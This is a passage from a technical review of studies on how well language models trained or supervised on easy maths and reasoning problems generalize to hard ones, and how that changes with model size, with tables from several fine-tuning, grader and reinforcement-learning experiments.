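2. Train a second model as a grader, also on easy problems. It reads a solution line by line and estimates how likely each step is to be correct. The step labels come either from people or from an automatic procedure.
3. Have the solver write many solutions to each hard problem, without giving either model the answer.
4. Use the grader's scores to choose among the solutions (reranking), or use them as the reward in reinforcement learning.

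Weighted voting, which adds up the grader's scores for all solutions that reach the same final answer, was the best form of reranking. In one level-5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre, and the question is how many metres it covers in 90 seconds. The right answer is 10, but 139 of the sampled solutions gave 36 and 99 gave 10. A majority vote would choose 36, which comes from mixing up hours and seconds. The grader's scores added up to 11.3 for 36 and 23.7 for 10, so weighted voting chose 10.

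### Easy and full supervision at 7 and 34 billion parameters

Sun and colleagues used the 7b and 34b versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics. The clearest comparison by size comes from the solvers without a grader. The table gives their accuracy on MATH500, which includes problems from all five difficulty levels. PRM800K and MetaMath are sets of worked solutions written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT respectively.

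| Solver | Training solutions | Levels 1–3 only | All levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7b | PRM800K | 19.8 | 20.6 | 0.8 |
| 34b | PRM800K | 24.8 | 25.6 | 0.8 |
| 7b | MetaMath | 30.0 | 31.4 | 1.4 |
| 34b | MetaMath | 32.2 | 35.4 | 3.2 |

The larger model does better in every column, but it loses at least as much from the lack of hard examples. With MetaMath the loss more than doubles, from 7 problems out of 500 to 16, though that difference could easily be noise. Still, if larger models needed hard examples less, the loss should be smaller for the larger model, and it isn't with either dataset. Sun and colleagues suggest that the PRM800K solutions, which they consider lower in quality, may teach only the format of an answer, while the MetaMath solutions teach how to solve the problems. This would explain why the choice of training problems for the solver matters more with MetaMath.

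The test behind these differences includes easy problems, and the comparison model trained on all levels, so the differences don't measure the remaining gap. For the 7b model, the paper also reports results on hard problems alone, including for a solver trained only on hard problems. That solver got 13.0% right with PRM800K and 15.3% with MetaMath, while the easy-trained one got 12.2% and 14.9%. There were about 260 hard problems, so the remaining gap is about two problems with PRM800K and one with MetaMath. Nobody ran the same comparison at 34b. The paper doesn't report SGR because easy-trained models sometimes beat models trained on every level, especially with reinforcement learning.

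Sun and colleagues also compared easy and hard examples in prompts at both model sizes, again testing on all levels. With MetaMath, hard examples beat easy ones by 2.4 points at 7b and 2.0 at 34b. With PRM800K, easy examples beat hard ones by 1.4 points at 7b and 2.4 at 34b. The trend with model size is no clearer here than in Hase and colleagues' results.

### The two headline results

The paper's abstract reports that, with human supervision on easy problems only, a 7b model scores 34.0% on MATH500 and a 34b model scores 52.5%. The difference can't be attributed to size alone, because the two results come from different methods. The 7b model was trained with reinforcement learning and gave a single answer to each problem. The 34b model had no reinforcement learning but generated 1,024 solutions to each problem, and the answer was chosen using the grader's scores. Much of the 34b model's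 advantage comes from the number of attempts. Without a grader, a 34b solver trained on easy problems gets 24.8% with one attempt and 46.0% with a majority vote over 256.

Reinforcement learning raised the 7b model's overall score from 28.8% to 34.0%, but most of the improvement was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more correct answers. With PRM800K, the gain on hard problems was larger, from 12.2% to 14.9%. These experiments covered only the 7b model, so they can't show whether the gains change with model size.

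### Why a grader might transfer better than a solver

A solver has to find a whole chain of steps, and one mistake usually makes the answer wrong, whereas a grader only has to recognize whether each step follows from the ones before it. Hard problems need longer and less obvious chains, but many of the steps, like converting units or rearranging an equation, also occur in easy problems. Sun and colleagues found some support for this in graders trained only on whether the final answer was right. These graders' judgements agreed more with a step-by-step grader's judgements than with whether the final answers were correct, so they too seem to have learned to check steps.

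Sun and colleagues conclude that graders generalize better from easy to hard problems than solvers do, because weighted voting improved on majority voting by more on hard problems than on easy ones. This result shows that the grader remains useful on hard problems, but majority voting also leaves less room for improvement on easy ones. A comparison with solvers would need to measure how much a grader loses without hard labels, and the reranking experiments don't measure this because they include no grader trained on hard problems.

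The effect of the grader's size is similarly unclear. A 34b grader substantially improved a 7b solver's answers, and a 7b grader still improved those of a 34b solver. The paper's programming experiments seem to give more support to the view that larger models gain more. In these experiments, the solver and grader were the same size and were trained only on introductory problems. On harder, interview-level problems, choosing the best of 16 programs instead of making a single attempt raised the share that passed every test from 3.0% to 5.0% at 7b and from 6.0% to 10.7% at 34b.

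However, the larger solver also gave its grader a correct program to choose on more problems. At least one of 16 programs was correct for 9.3% of these problems at 7b and 18.3% at 34b. When a correct program existed, the grader therefore chose one roughly 54% of the time at 7b and 58% at 34b. On these numbers, the larger gain came almost entirely from the solver.

One result in mathematics counts against the premise that larger models have much more of the needed skill. The 34b solver was far better than the 7b one with a single attempt, but its advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew towards 1,024. Some of the 7b model's successes after many attempts must be lucky guesses, but the rest suggest that it could already solve many of the same problems, only much less reliably. If so, a good grader might help the smaller model more than the larger one.

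### An earlier finding on graders and size

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) had already studied how graders change with size in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, using LLaMA-type models with 3, 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. They trained each model to pick the response that better follows an instruction, then tested it on a different kind of instruction. For six of the tests, the training instructions were easy and the test instructions were hard. These six covered general instructions, school science, mathematics, programming, ranking puzzles and Raven's matrices (pattern-completion puzzles).

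The paper groups these six with other "extreme" shifts, such as training on programming and testing on American history. Across the extreme shifts, larger graders did better, and they improved faster with size than the same models did zero-shot. They showed no such improvement on tests of whether the grader had learned the wrong lesson, for example by preferring a disobedient response when the instruction offers $100 for disobeying. A larger grader may thus generalize further from its training without being more likely to reward the right thing.

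The trend is an average over all the extreme shifts, so it may not hold for the six easy-to-hard tests. Results on those six were mixed even at 30b. Training on easy general instructions clearly beat zero-shot performance on hard ones, while training on easy programming problems left the model slightly worse than zero-shot on hard ones.

### Larger models also learn more from hard problems

Clymer and colleagues found that accuracy after training directly on the target task also rose with model size. This is the main objection to the view, because SGR rises only if the benefit of easy training grows by a larger factor than the benefit of hard training.

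The Qwen3 study allows a rough check of this view, with Countdown standing in for the easy data and the mathematics problems for the hard data. The table leaves out the 1.7B model, which neither dataset helped on these tests.

| Test and model | Before training | Countdown | Mathematics | Share of the gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 4b | 11.0 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 51% | 9.7 |
| AIME, 8b | 12.0 | 26.0 | 47.7 | 39% | 21.7 |
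| AIME, 14b | 14.7 | 41.7 | 66.0 | 53% | 24.3 |
| MATH500, 4b | 70.8 | 83.8 | 86.2 | 84% | 2.4 |
| MATH500, 8b | 76.8 | 87.6 | 90.1 | 81% | 2.5 |
| MATH500, 14b | 77.8 | 91.5 | 95.1 | 79% | 3.6 |

On AIME, the gain from Countdown training grew from 10 points at 4b to 27 at 14b, as the argument from capability predicts. But the gain from mathematics training grew from 20 points to 51, so Countdown gave about half as much at both sizes, and the accuracy gap between the two kinds of training more than doubled. On MATH500, Countdown's gain fell slightly as a fraction of the gain from mathematics training.

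These shares aren't SGRs. Countdown contains almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, so it differs from the other dataset in subject as well as difficulty, and the mathematics problems aren't all hard. AIME has only 30 problems, so its shares are also imprecise. A proper test would split one set of mathematics problems by difficulty and train every model size on each half. The researchers have released their data and training code, so this would be fairly easy.

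## The view that hard problems are needed: reinforcement learning in mathematics

Fine-tuning on worked solutions gives a model something to imitate on every problem, even one it can already solve. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answers, the model learns only from its own attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem it always solves. If larger models reliably solve more of the problems people find easy, they should run out of easy problems to learn from sooner, and SGR should fall with size.

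### Eight attempts at one problem

In GRPO, the algorithm used in most of these studies, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward across the model's attempts at the same problem. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the model makes eight attempts at a problem.

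- If all eight fail, the average is 0 and so is every advantage. Nothing changes.
- If four succeed, the average is 0.5. The correct attempts get +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5, so the model learns to prefer whatever it did in the correct ones.
- If all eight succeed, the average is 1 and every advantage is 0 again.

How often a problem is useful therefore depends on the model's chance of solving it.

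| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that eight attempts give a mixed result |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 8% |

If a small model solves an easy problem half the time and a larger model solves it 99% of the time, the small model learns from it nearly every time and the larger one about one time in twelve. The reverse is true of a hard problem that the small model solves 1% of the time and the larger one half the time. As a single model improves, it likewise learns less from easy problems and more from hard ones. Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, point out that a fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as training goes on, and they generate new problems during training at the limit of what the model can do.

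Training on rare successes is also risky. Many versions of GRPO divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so one success in eight gets an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 when half the attempts succeed. The larger advantage helps if the reasoning was sound, but hurts if the model guessed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a 1.5B model that trained on a single geometry problem and earned rewards for writing only the answer, 40. Its average answer to other problems shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

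It is also difficult to tell an impossible problem from a hard one. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that training improved performance on problems labelled unlearnable, at roughly a third of the rate for learnable ones.

### Small models trained on levels 1–3 or on everything

Leaving hard problems out of training can improve small models' results even on hard test problems. In April 2026, *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model with GRPO on four MATH subjects (algebra, geometry, number theory, and counting and probability), using either levels 1–3 or all five levels. The models made four attempts at each problem. The table gives their accuracy, weighting the four subjects equally at each level.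 The last row weights all 2,680 test problems equally.

| Test level | 0.5b, levels 1–3 | 0.5b, all | 1.5b, levels 1–3 | 1.5b, all | 3b, levels 1–3 | 3b, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7 | 33.7 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| 2 | 32.2 | 31.7 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 56.9 | 61.7 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 19.8 | 43.3 | 41.6 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 12.5 | 19.0 | 18.9 |
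| Whole test | 21.5 | 18.7 | 38.4 | 36.6 | 46.9 | 47.0 |

The 1.5B model scored 29.0% on level 4 when trained without level-4 problems and 24.9% when trained with them. The smaller amount of data doesn't explain the improvement, because training on a random sample of all levels, the same size as the easy set, gave worse results than training on the full set.

On levels 4 and 5 together, the advantage of easy data shows no trend with model size. Counting every problem equally, models with easy-only training solved more of the 1,377 problems than models with full training, by 20 at 0.5b (1.5 points), 45 at 1.5b (3.3 points) and 29 at 3b (2.1 points). The advantage in the last row does seem to shrink with size, from 2.8 points to 1.8 to nothing, but the 3b model lost its advantage on the easy test problems. The 3b figure for levels 4 and 5 also depends heavily on one subject. On level-4 algebra,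 the 3b model scored 63.6% with easy-only training and 51.6% with full training, while full training was slightly ahead in the other three subjects at that level. The paper doesn't report repeated runs, so the algebra gap could be chance.

By the learning-signal argument, unsolvable problems should be useless, but here they seem to have done harm. The reward scheme may be part of the reason. The penalty was between 1.2 and 2.3 points for a wrong answer, depending on the level, and 6 points for an answer that the program couldn't find in the text. Four failed attempts could therefore earn different rewards, and the model could learn to finish in the right format without getting any closer to a solution. Solutions were also limited to 768 tokens, and the models trained on all levels gave no readable answer to 13–20% of level-5 problems.

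The study compares training on easy problems with training on all problems, including the easy ones. The researchers trained no model on levels 4–5 alone, so the remaining gap and SGR can't be calculated from the results. They expect the trend to reverse at 70 billion parameters and above, but the largest model they tried had 3 billion.

They also trained models on GSM8K, which is easier still, and tested them on MATH problems with numerical answers. The 0.5b model scored lower than it did after training on all of MATH (16.3% against 20.2%), but the 1.5b and 3b models scored 5.6 and 2.9 points higher. The easier problems may not be what helped, because the GSM8K runs also used a learning rate more than three times as high and went through the data twice instead of once. The results therefore only tentatively suggest that somewhat larger models transfer better from easy problems.

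### The hardest tenth of a grade-school dataset

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They had each model attempt every GSM8K training problem five times, then trained it with GRPO on the 10% of problems it failed most often, the 10% it solved most often, or a random 10%. The table gives the improvement on the ordinary GSM8K test in percentage points.

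| Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4b | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14b | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 (14b) | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

The learning-signal argument explains much of this. When Qwen3-4b trained on the easiest tenth of the problems, 3.7% of training steps had a mix of right and wrong attempts, compared with 34.1% on the hardest tenth. For Llama, which started out much weaker, the figures were 20.9% and 55.2%. Llama also learned nearly as well from the easiest problems as from the hardest. Across all models and selections, the share of mixed steps accounted for about two thirds of the variation in improvement.

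The title overstates the results. Training on a random tenth of the problems came within 5 points of training on the hardest tenth for every model, so a developer mainly needs to avoid a set made up entirely of problems the model has mastered. The improvements are also suspiciously large. A model that gains 39 points can't have started above 61%, which is low for a recent 14b model on grade-school arithmetic. On some of the "hard" problems, the model may have given the right answer in a form the grading program didn't accept. Pikus and colleagues also report that only training on the hardest tenth helped Qwen3-4b on AIME 2025, but that test had 15 questions, and the model went from solving five to solving six.

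The "hard" problems in this study are the hardest tenth of GSM8K, which are grade-school problems that people can label reliably. The study shows that a model needs training problems it sometimes gets wrong, but not that supervision requires anyone to label problems that people find hard.

It also doesn't show that harder problems are always better. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* grouped MATH problems by how often the model solved them in eight attempts before training, then trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math on each group. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

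| Training problems | 1.5b | 7b |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.9 | 36.1 |
| Solved reliably | 33.6 | 43.0 |
| Solved at least once | 38.1 | 47.6 |
| Never solved | 31.9 | 35.5 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 |

Training on problems that the model never solved barely improved the 1.5B model and made the 7B model slightly worse. The best training set consisted of all the problems the model had solved at least once. This is compatible with the results from GSM8K, where even the hardest tenth contained many problems that the models could sometimes solve.

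### Mixing easy problems with very hard ones

If training on easy problems builds skills that a model can combine, it might eventually help with problems the model has never solved. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4b. They collected 256 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts at each, and trained it either on these alone or on these together with easy problems that it solved about 30% of the time.

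Adding easy problems sped up progress on the hard ones at first, but progress then levelled off, and fewer of the hard problems were solved in the end. The table shows first-try accuracy on the hard training problems and on two recent mathematics contests.

| Training problems | Hard set | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.6 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
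| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 61.9 | 37.0 |

Qu and colleagues attribute the drop in the first column to interference, in which the algorithm keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards, and this hurts its performance on problems where it rarely earns any. In a small experiment with one hard problem and one easy one, the interference was strongest when the two problems were unrelated.

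But the hard set is part of the training data, so the first column shows how well the model learned those problems. On contest problems it hadn't trained on, adding easy problems raised scores by 6 to 12 points. The hard-only model gained 13 points on its own training set but less than 2 on either contest. These results favour including easy data if the goal is to solve new problems of contest difficulty. But the contests are easier for this model than the 256 hard problems, so they don't show how it would do on new problems that hard.

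POPE is designed to overcome the interference by showing the model the beginning of a human-written solution during training. With about 1,000 easy problems in the mix, it raised accuracy on the hard set from 2.2% to 14.0%. But it requires people who can solve the hard problems, a requirement that training on easy problems was meant to avoid.

### First-try accuracy and success within many attempts

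Researchers disagree about hard data partly because they measure success differently. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@128 is the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is right. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time scores 0.02 on it under pass@1 but more than 0.9 under pass@128. Training can therefore raise pass@1 while lowering pass@128 if it makes the model more reliable on problems it often solves but less likely to solve those it rarely does.

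Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found this pattern in Qwen2.5-3b. They trained it on MATH problems grouped by how often a trained model solved them, leaving out those it never solved. Most of the improvement in first-try accuracy came from the easy groups and little came from the hard group, but the pass@128 results look different.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH500 |
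|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |

Training on easy problems lowered pass@128 on all three tests, while training on hard problems left it about the same. The overall figures combine two opposite changes, which became clearer when Nguyen and colleagues extended the training on hard problems from 512 steps to 2,048. The model solved more and more of the problems it had never solved before training, but it also began to fail on easy ones it used to solve.

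Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model very little. The trained models stayed so close to their starting point that a simple linear approximation predicted their behaviour well, which wasn't true of fine-tuned models. Such small changes are enough to make a model more reliable at a method it already knows, but perhaps not to teach it a new one. If that's right, reinforcement learning on easy problems mostly brings out what a model can already do, much as Hase and colleagues supposed for prompting.

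These are single runs, and the only other model tested, Llama-3.2-3b, was the same size. Training Llama on hard problems kept its pass@128 higher than training on all the problems did, but pass@128 on OlympiadBench and MATH500 still fell below that of the untrained model. The results do suggest a weakness in SGR, which is usually measured with first-try accuracy. An easy-trained model could have a high SGR even if it could no longer solve some hard problems at all. How much that loss matters depends on whether something, such as a grader trained on easy problems, can pick out the one correct attempt in 128.

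### Does the need for hard problems grow with size?

Three of these studies compare models of different sizes from the same family. The table shows how many points higher models scored after training on the harder or fuller set than on the easier one. "Shuffled objects", which Pikus and colleagues used alongside GSM8K, is a puzzle about tracking objects that people swap.

| Comparison | Smaller model | Larger model |
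|---|---|---|
| Pikus and colleagues, GSM8K, hardest tenth against easiest | 30.7 (4b) | 31.2 (14b) |
| Same study, shuffled objects | 12.8 (4b) | 19.2 (14b) |
| Same study, GSM8K, problems the model usually failed against equally many others | 16 (4b) | 15 (8b) |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, all problems against reliably solved ones | 4.1 (1.5b) | 3.7 (7b) |
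| *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, levels 4–5, all problems against levels 1–3 | −3.3 (1.5b) | −2.1 (3b) |

The difference clearly grows with model size only on the shuffled objects problems, by about eight answers out of 125. On the others it hardly changes.

An experiment outside mathematics points the other way. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to calculate probabilities in networks of causes and effects. Each model trained on one of three types of question. The gap between models trained on the tested type and models trained on another type generally shrank as size increased. The types differ in kind as well as in difficulty, so this isn't quite the gap between training on easy problems and training on hard ones. The 32B models also had only a third as many reinforcement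 learning steps as the smaller ones, which gave them less time to specialize. But the gap also shrank with ordinary fine-tuning, where all sizes followed the same schedule.

Neither these results nor the table rule out the learning-signal argument, because none of the experiments tested a fixed set of problems that had become too easy for a larger model. Pikus and colleagues and the study of Qwen2.5-Math let each model sort the problems for itself, so the larger model got an "easy" set suited to its own ability. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* did use a fixed set, but even its 3b model solved only about 60% of the test problems at levels 1–3, so it still had plenty to learn from problems at those levels.

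The claim that larger models need hard data more is therefore an inference from how the algorithm works. The inference seems sound for models that have nearly mastered the easy set. For example, the fine-tuned 14b Qwen3 model that scored 95% on MATH500 would give a mix of right and wrong answers on few of the benchmark's easier problems. But the inference depends on capability rather than size, since a small model that had mastered the same problems would learn just as little from them.

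Such a model needs problems that it sometimes fails and whose answers someone can still check. In a few subjects, a computer can generate an unlimited number of them. *RLVE* (2025) trained a 7B model on sorting and multiplication, and made the problems harder as the model improved, for example by adding digits. This kept training from stalling on problems that had become too easy, and the program that generated the problems always had the right answer. For college biology, people would have to write and label the harder questions.

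## The view that easy training transfers little at any size: difficulty measured by models

In reinforcement learning, how useful a problem is depends on how often the model solves it, regardless of how hard people find it. In November 2025, Yeganeh Kordi and four colleagues applied a similar idea to ordinary fine-tuning in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They ranked questions by how often thousands of language models got them wrong, then trained seven models on narrow slices of that ranking. They concluded that training on easy questions improves performance on much harder ones very little, whatever the size of the model.

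### Ranking questions by how many models fail them

The rankings use data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that records how open models answer each question on standard tests. Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had answered each of the six datasets. To turn these answers into difficulty scores, Kordi and colleagues used the Rasch model, the simplest form of Item Response Theory. The Rasch model gives each language model a number for ability, θ, and each question a number for difficulty, β. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two:

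P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The table works this out for two invented models and two invented questions.

| | Easy question (β = −1) | Hard question (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model (θ = 0) | 73% | 12% |
| Strong model (θ = 2) | 95% | 50% |

θ and β are both unknown, so the researchers estimated them by searching for the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. A question gets a high β if most models failed it.

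Kordi and colleagues prefer the Rasch model to counting wrong answers because it estimates ability and difficulty together. But if every model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in essentially the same order as a count of how many models got each one right. They also tried more elaborate versions, including ones that allow for guessing, but these gave strange results. One version placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale.

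The difficulty ranking stayed almost the same when it was based on a random quarter of the models, with a rank correlation of at least 0.998 (1 would mean an identical order). Two newer Qwen3 models that played no part in the ranking also did worse as difficulty rose. However, many models on such leaderboards are modified copies of the same few base models, so they probably share weaknesses.

A common ranking is useful for studying size because the easy and hard questions are the same for every model, unlike in some of the reinforcement learning studies.

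### Training on one tenth at a time

The researchers divided each ranked dataset into ten equal bins, from bin 0 (easiest) to bin 9 (hardest). Three of the datasets are new to this comparison. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options. BBH is a collection of reasoning tasks that were difficult for earlier language models. MuSR contains questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries of around 1,000 words. The last column of the table shows how much one question changes the score on a bin.

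| Dataset | Questions | Models behind the ranking | Questions per bin | One question, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 4,359 | about 1,203 | 0.1 |
| BBH | 5,250 | 4,354 | 525 | 0.2 |
| MATH | 1,324 | 4,437 | about 132 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 5,870 | about 132 | 0.8 |
| ARC | 1,170 | 5,611 | 117 | 0.9 |
| MuSR | 756 | 4,433 | about 76 | 1.3 |

They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. For each of the six datasets, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model on each of the ten bins for five epochs, which made 420 training runs. They tested each copy on the other nine bins, leaving out the training bin because the model had already seen those answers. They then subtracted the model's zero-shot accuracy on each test bin from its accuracy after fine-tuning.

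### Results by dataset

For the 14B Qwen model, the gains were largest in the bins next to the training bin and shrank with distance. Accuracy often fell below the zero-shot score when the training and test bins were far apart.

The limited transfer from easy training is clearest on MMLU-Pro. Training on the easiest bin helped with other easy questions, but results quickly got worse from bin 5 upwards. On BBH, models trained on the hardest bins did worse on easy questions than they had with no training, so transfer from hard to easy can fail too.

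On ARC, training on any bin changed almost nothing. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer between difficulty levels, but the Llama models showed none for most bins.

An earlier experiment seems to fit the main pattern. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced datasets with a numerical difficulty score for every problem. Kordi and colleagues report that fine-tuning in that work also helped most on problems similar in difficulty to the training problems.

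### From 1 to 14 billion parameters

The appendix has heatmaps for each of the six smaller models, showing the gain or loss for every pair of training and test bins. The researchers describe all six as broadly consistent with the 14b results. The Qwen models at 1.5b, 3b and 7b show the same limited transfer, along with the moderate gains on GSM8K. The Llama models at 1b, 3b and 8b also show limited transfer, but mostly without those gains. The researchers cite the 7b and 14b Qwen models and the 8b Llama as examples where training on hard questions doesn't improve results on easy ones, or makes them worse.

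Kordi and colleagues conclude that the pattern comes from the data, not the model, and they expect it to hold at larger sizes. Their evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of runs, because they compare the heatmaps only as whole patterns and don't calculate how fast the gains fade at each size. They could therefore have missed a moderate trend. Reporting the average gain on bins 7–9 after training on bins 0–2 for each of the seven models would be useful.

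The GSM8K results are also a problem for their explanation. The Qwen and Llama models trained on the same questions in the same bins, but only the Qwen models showed much transfer. If the data alone set the limit, the model family shouldn't matter. Qwen2.5 models are generally better at mathematics than Llama models of similar size, so capability may matter here even if parameter count doesn't.

The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, while the flat result of Hase and colleagues rests mainly on comparing 7b and 70b models. A change that appears between 14b and 70b therefore wouldn't show up here.

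### How far this contradicts the flat share

These results contradict the flat share less than they seem to, because the two studies report different quantities. The heatmaps give only the numerator of the SGR fraction, since the denominator requires the score on the training bin, which is missing.

To estimate SGR on bin 9, we can treat the model trained on the neighbouring bin 8 as the hard-trained model and the one trained on bin 0 as the easy-trained model. The table shows three invented cases.

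| Case | Gain on bin 9 after training on bin 0 | Gain on bin 9 after training on bin 8 | Approximate SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer fades with distance | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Easy training does harm | −2 | 3 | −67% |
| No training helps | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The description of MMLU-Pro fits one of the first two cases. If the share is positive, the estimate is probably too high, since training on bin 8 presumably helps with bin 9 less than training on other bin 9 questions would. The SGR on MMLU-Pro is therefore unlikely to be high, despite the missing scores. The researchers could have measured it directly by training on half of a bin and testing on the other half, with about 600 questions in each.

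ARC looks like the third case. In the prompting experiments with Llama-2-70b, hard ARC examples raised accuracy by almost 7 points. Here, no bin helped much, not even a neighbouring one, so easy questions had hardly any benefit to recover. Kordi and colleagues count this as a lack of generalization, but it doesn't show that easy ARC questions are worse training data than hard ones.

The losses below zero-shot are also hard to interpret. All seven models had already been through instruction training, in which a developer teaches a model to answer questions and follow requests. Further fine-tuning can teach such a model something useful while damaging what it could already do. If the damage lowers the scores of an easy-trained and a hard-trained model by 3 points each, both look worse compared with zero-shot, but the gap between them doesn't change. General damage can't explain why the gains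 shrink with distance, though, so this objection doesn't undermine the main finding.

Ten bins also allow a much bigger jump in difficulty from training to test than a split into easy and hard halves. Hase and colleagues themselves saw some decline when the training questions were far easier than the test questions.

### Hard for people and hard for models

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from how the two studies define difficulty. Kordi and colleagues compared their ranking with measures of human difficulty and found mostly weak correlations. The table gives the highest correlations they report and some of the lowest. A value of 0 would mean the rankings are unrelated.

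| Dataset | Measure of human difficulty | Correlation with model difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR | Answer length | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer length | −0.28 |

School grade and expert ratings did no better. One ARC question for third-graders asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Llama 3 70b and Qwen2.5 72b both got it wrong, and it was in the hardest bin. An eighth-grade question about the downside of building a dam was in the easiest bin.

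These correlations may exaggerate the mismatch, partly because question length and answer length are poor measures of what people find hard. The researchers also calculated each correlation within a single dataset, and some of the datasets cover a narrow range of difficulty. Their MATH problems all come from level 5, and their ARC questions appear to come only from ARC-Challenge, the harder of ARC's two parts. The measures would almost certainly agree more across questions ranging from third-grade science to college physics.

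Results from real students are better evidence. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, also fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models and compared the resulting difficulty estimates with difficulty measured on real test-takers. The correlation was 0.13 for US medical licensing questions, about 0.3 for two sets of English-language questions and 0.39 for SAT mathematics. One reason for the low medical figure is that about three quarters of the questions were each solved by at least 90% of the models, so the models' answers barely separate those questions by difficulty.

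The mismatch also ran mostly in one direction. Among the third of the medical questions that students found hardest, about 70% were easy for nearly all the models. Questions that were easy for people but hard for models, as in the rolling ball example, were rare on these exams. On each of the four tests, most models failed no more than 1.3% of the questions in the third that people found easiest.

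*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI grading of short written answers, similarly found that the answers human graders disagree on aren't necessarily the ones that models grade badly.

Kordi and colleagues use the mismatch to explain the earlier results. If human and model difficulty are nearly unrelated, the questions people find easy and the questions people find hard contain a similar mix of easy, medium and hard questions for models. The two sets would then be like two random samples, and training on either would work about equally well. SGR would be close to 100% at 7b and at 70b, even without any transfer from questions that are easy for the model to ones that are hard for it.

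One result from Hase and colleagues fits this explanation. Their largest remaining gap, 17 points on StrategyQA, appeared when they sorted questions by how badly small models did on them.

But if this explanation is right, it's partly good news for supervision. Developers need questions that people can label, preferably including some that are hard for the model, and the mismatch would mean that such questions exist. It would help less with problems that nobody can solve yet. Those are probably hard for people and models alike, so few of the questions people can label might be as hard for the model.

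### Weaknesses in the experiments

Many of the individual results are unreliable because the bins are small. With 76 questions per bin, the margin of error on a single MuSR score is about 11 points either way, compared with about 3 points on MMLU-Pro. Comparing two scores on the same questions is somewhat more precise, but the researchers used only one random seed. They also tried two datasets whose bins were not much smaller than MuSR's, with fewer than 55 questions each, but left them out of the main results because the models showed no clear sign of learning.

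The amount of training also varied, from about 750 steps on an MMLU-Pro bin to about 50 on a MuSR bin. The MMLU-Pro and BBH results therefore deserve the most weight.

Every MATH problem used comes from level 5, so even the "easy" bins contain problems that people find hard. Training on the dataset's own solutions lowered every model's score, so the researchers replaced them with correct solutions written by the 14b Qwen or the 8b Llama, keeping the originals where neither model solved the problem. The originals presumably remain most often in the hardest bins, so the bins differ in solution style as well as difficulty. Replacing the solutions also complicates the comparison by size, because the 14b Qwen model trained on its own solutions, while the 1.5b model trained on those of a model nine times larger.

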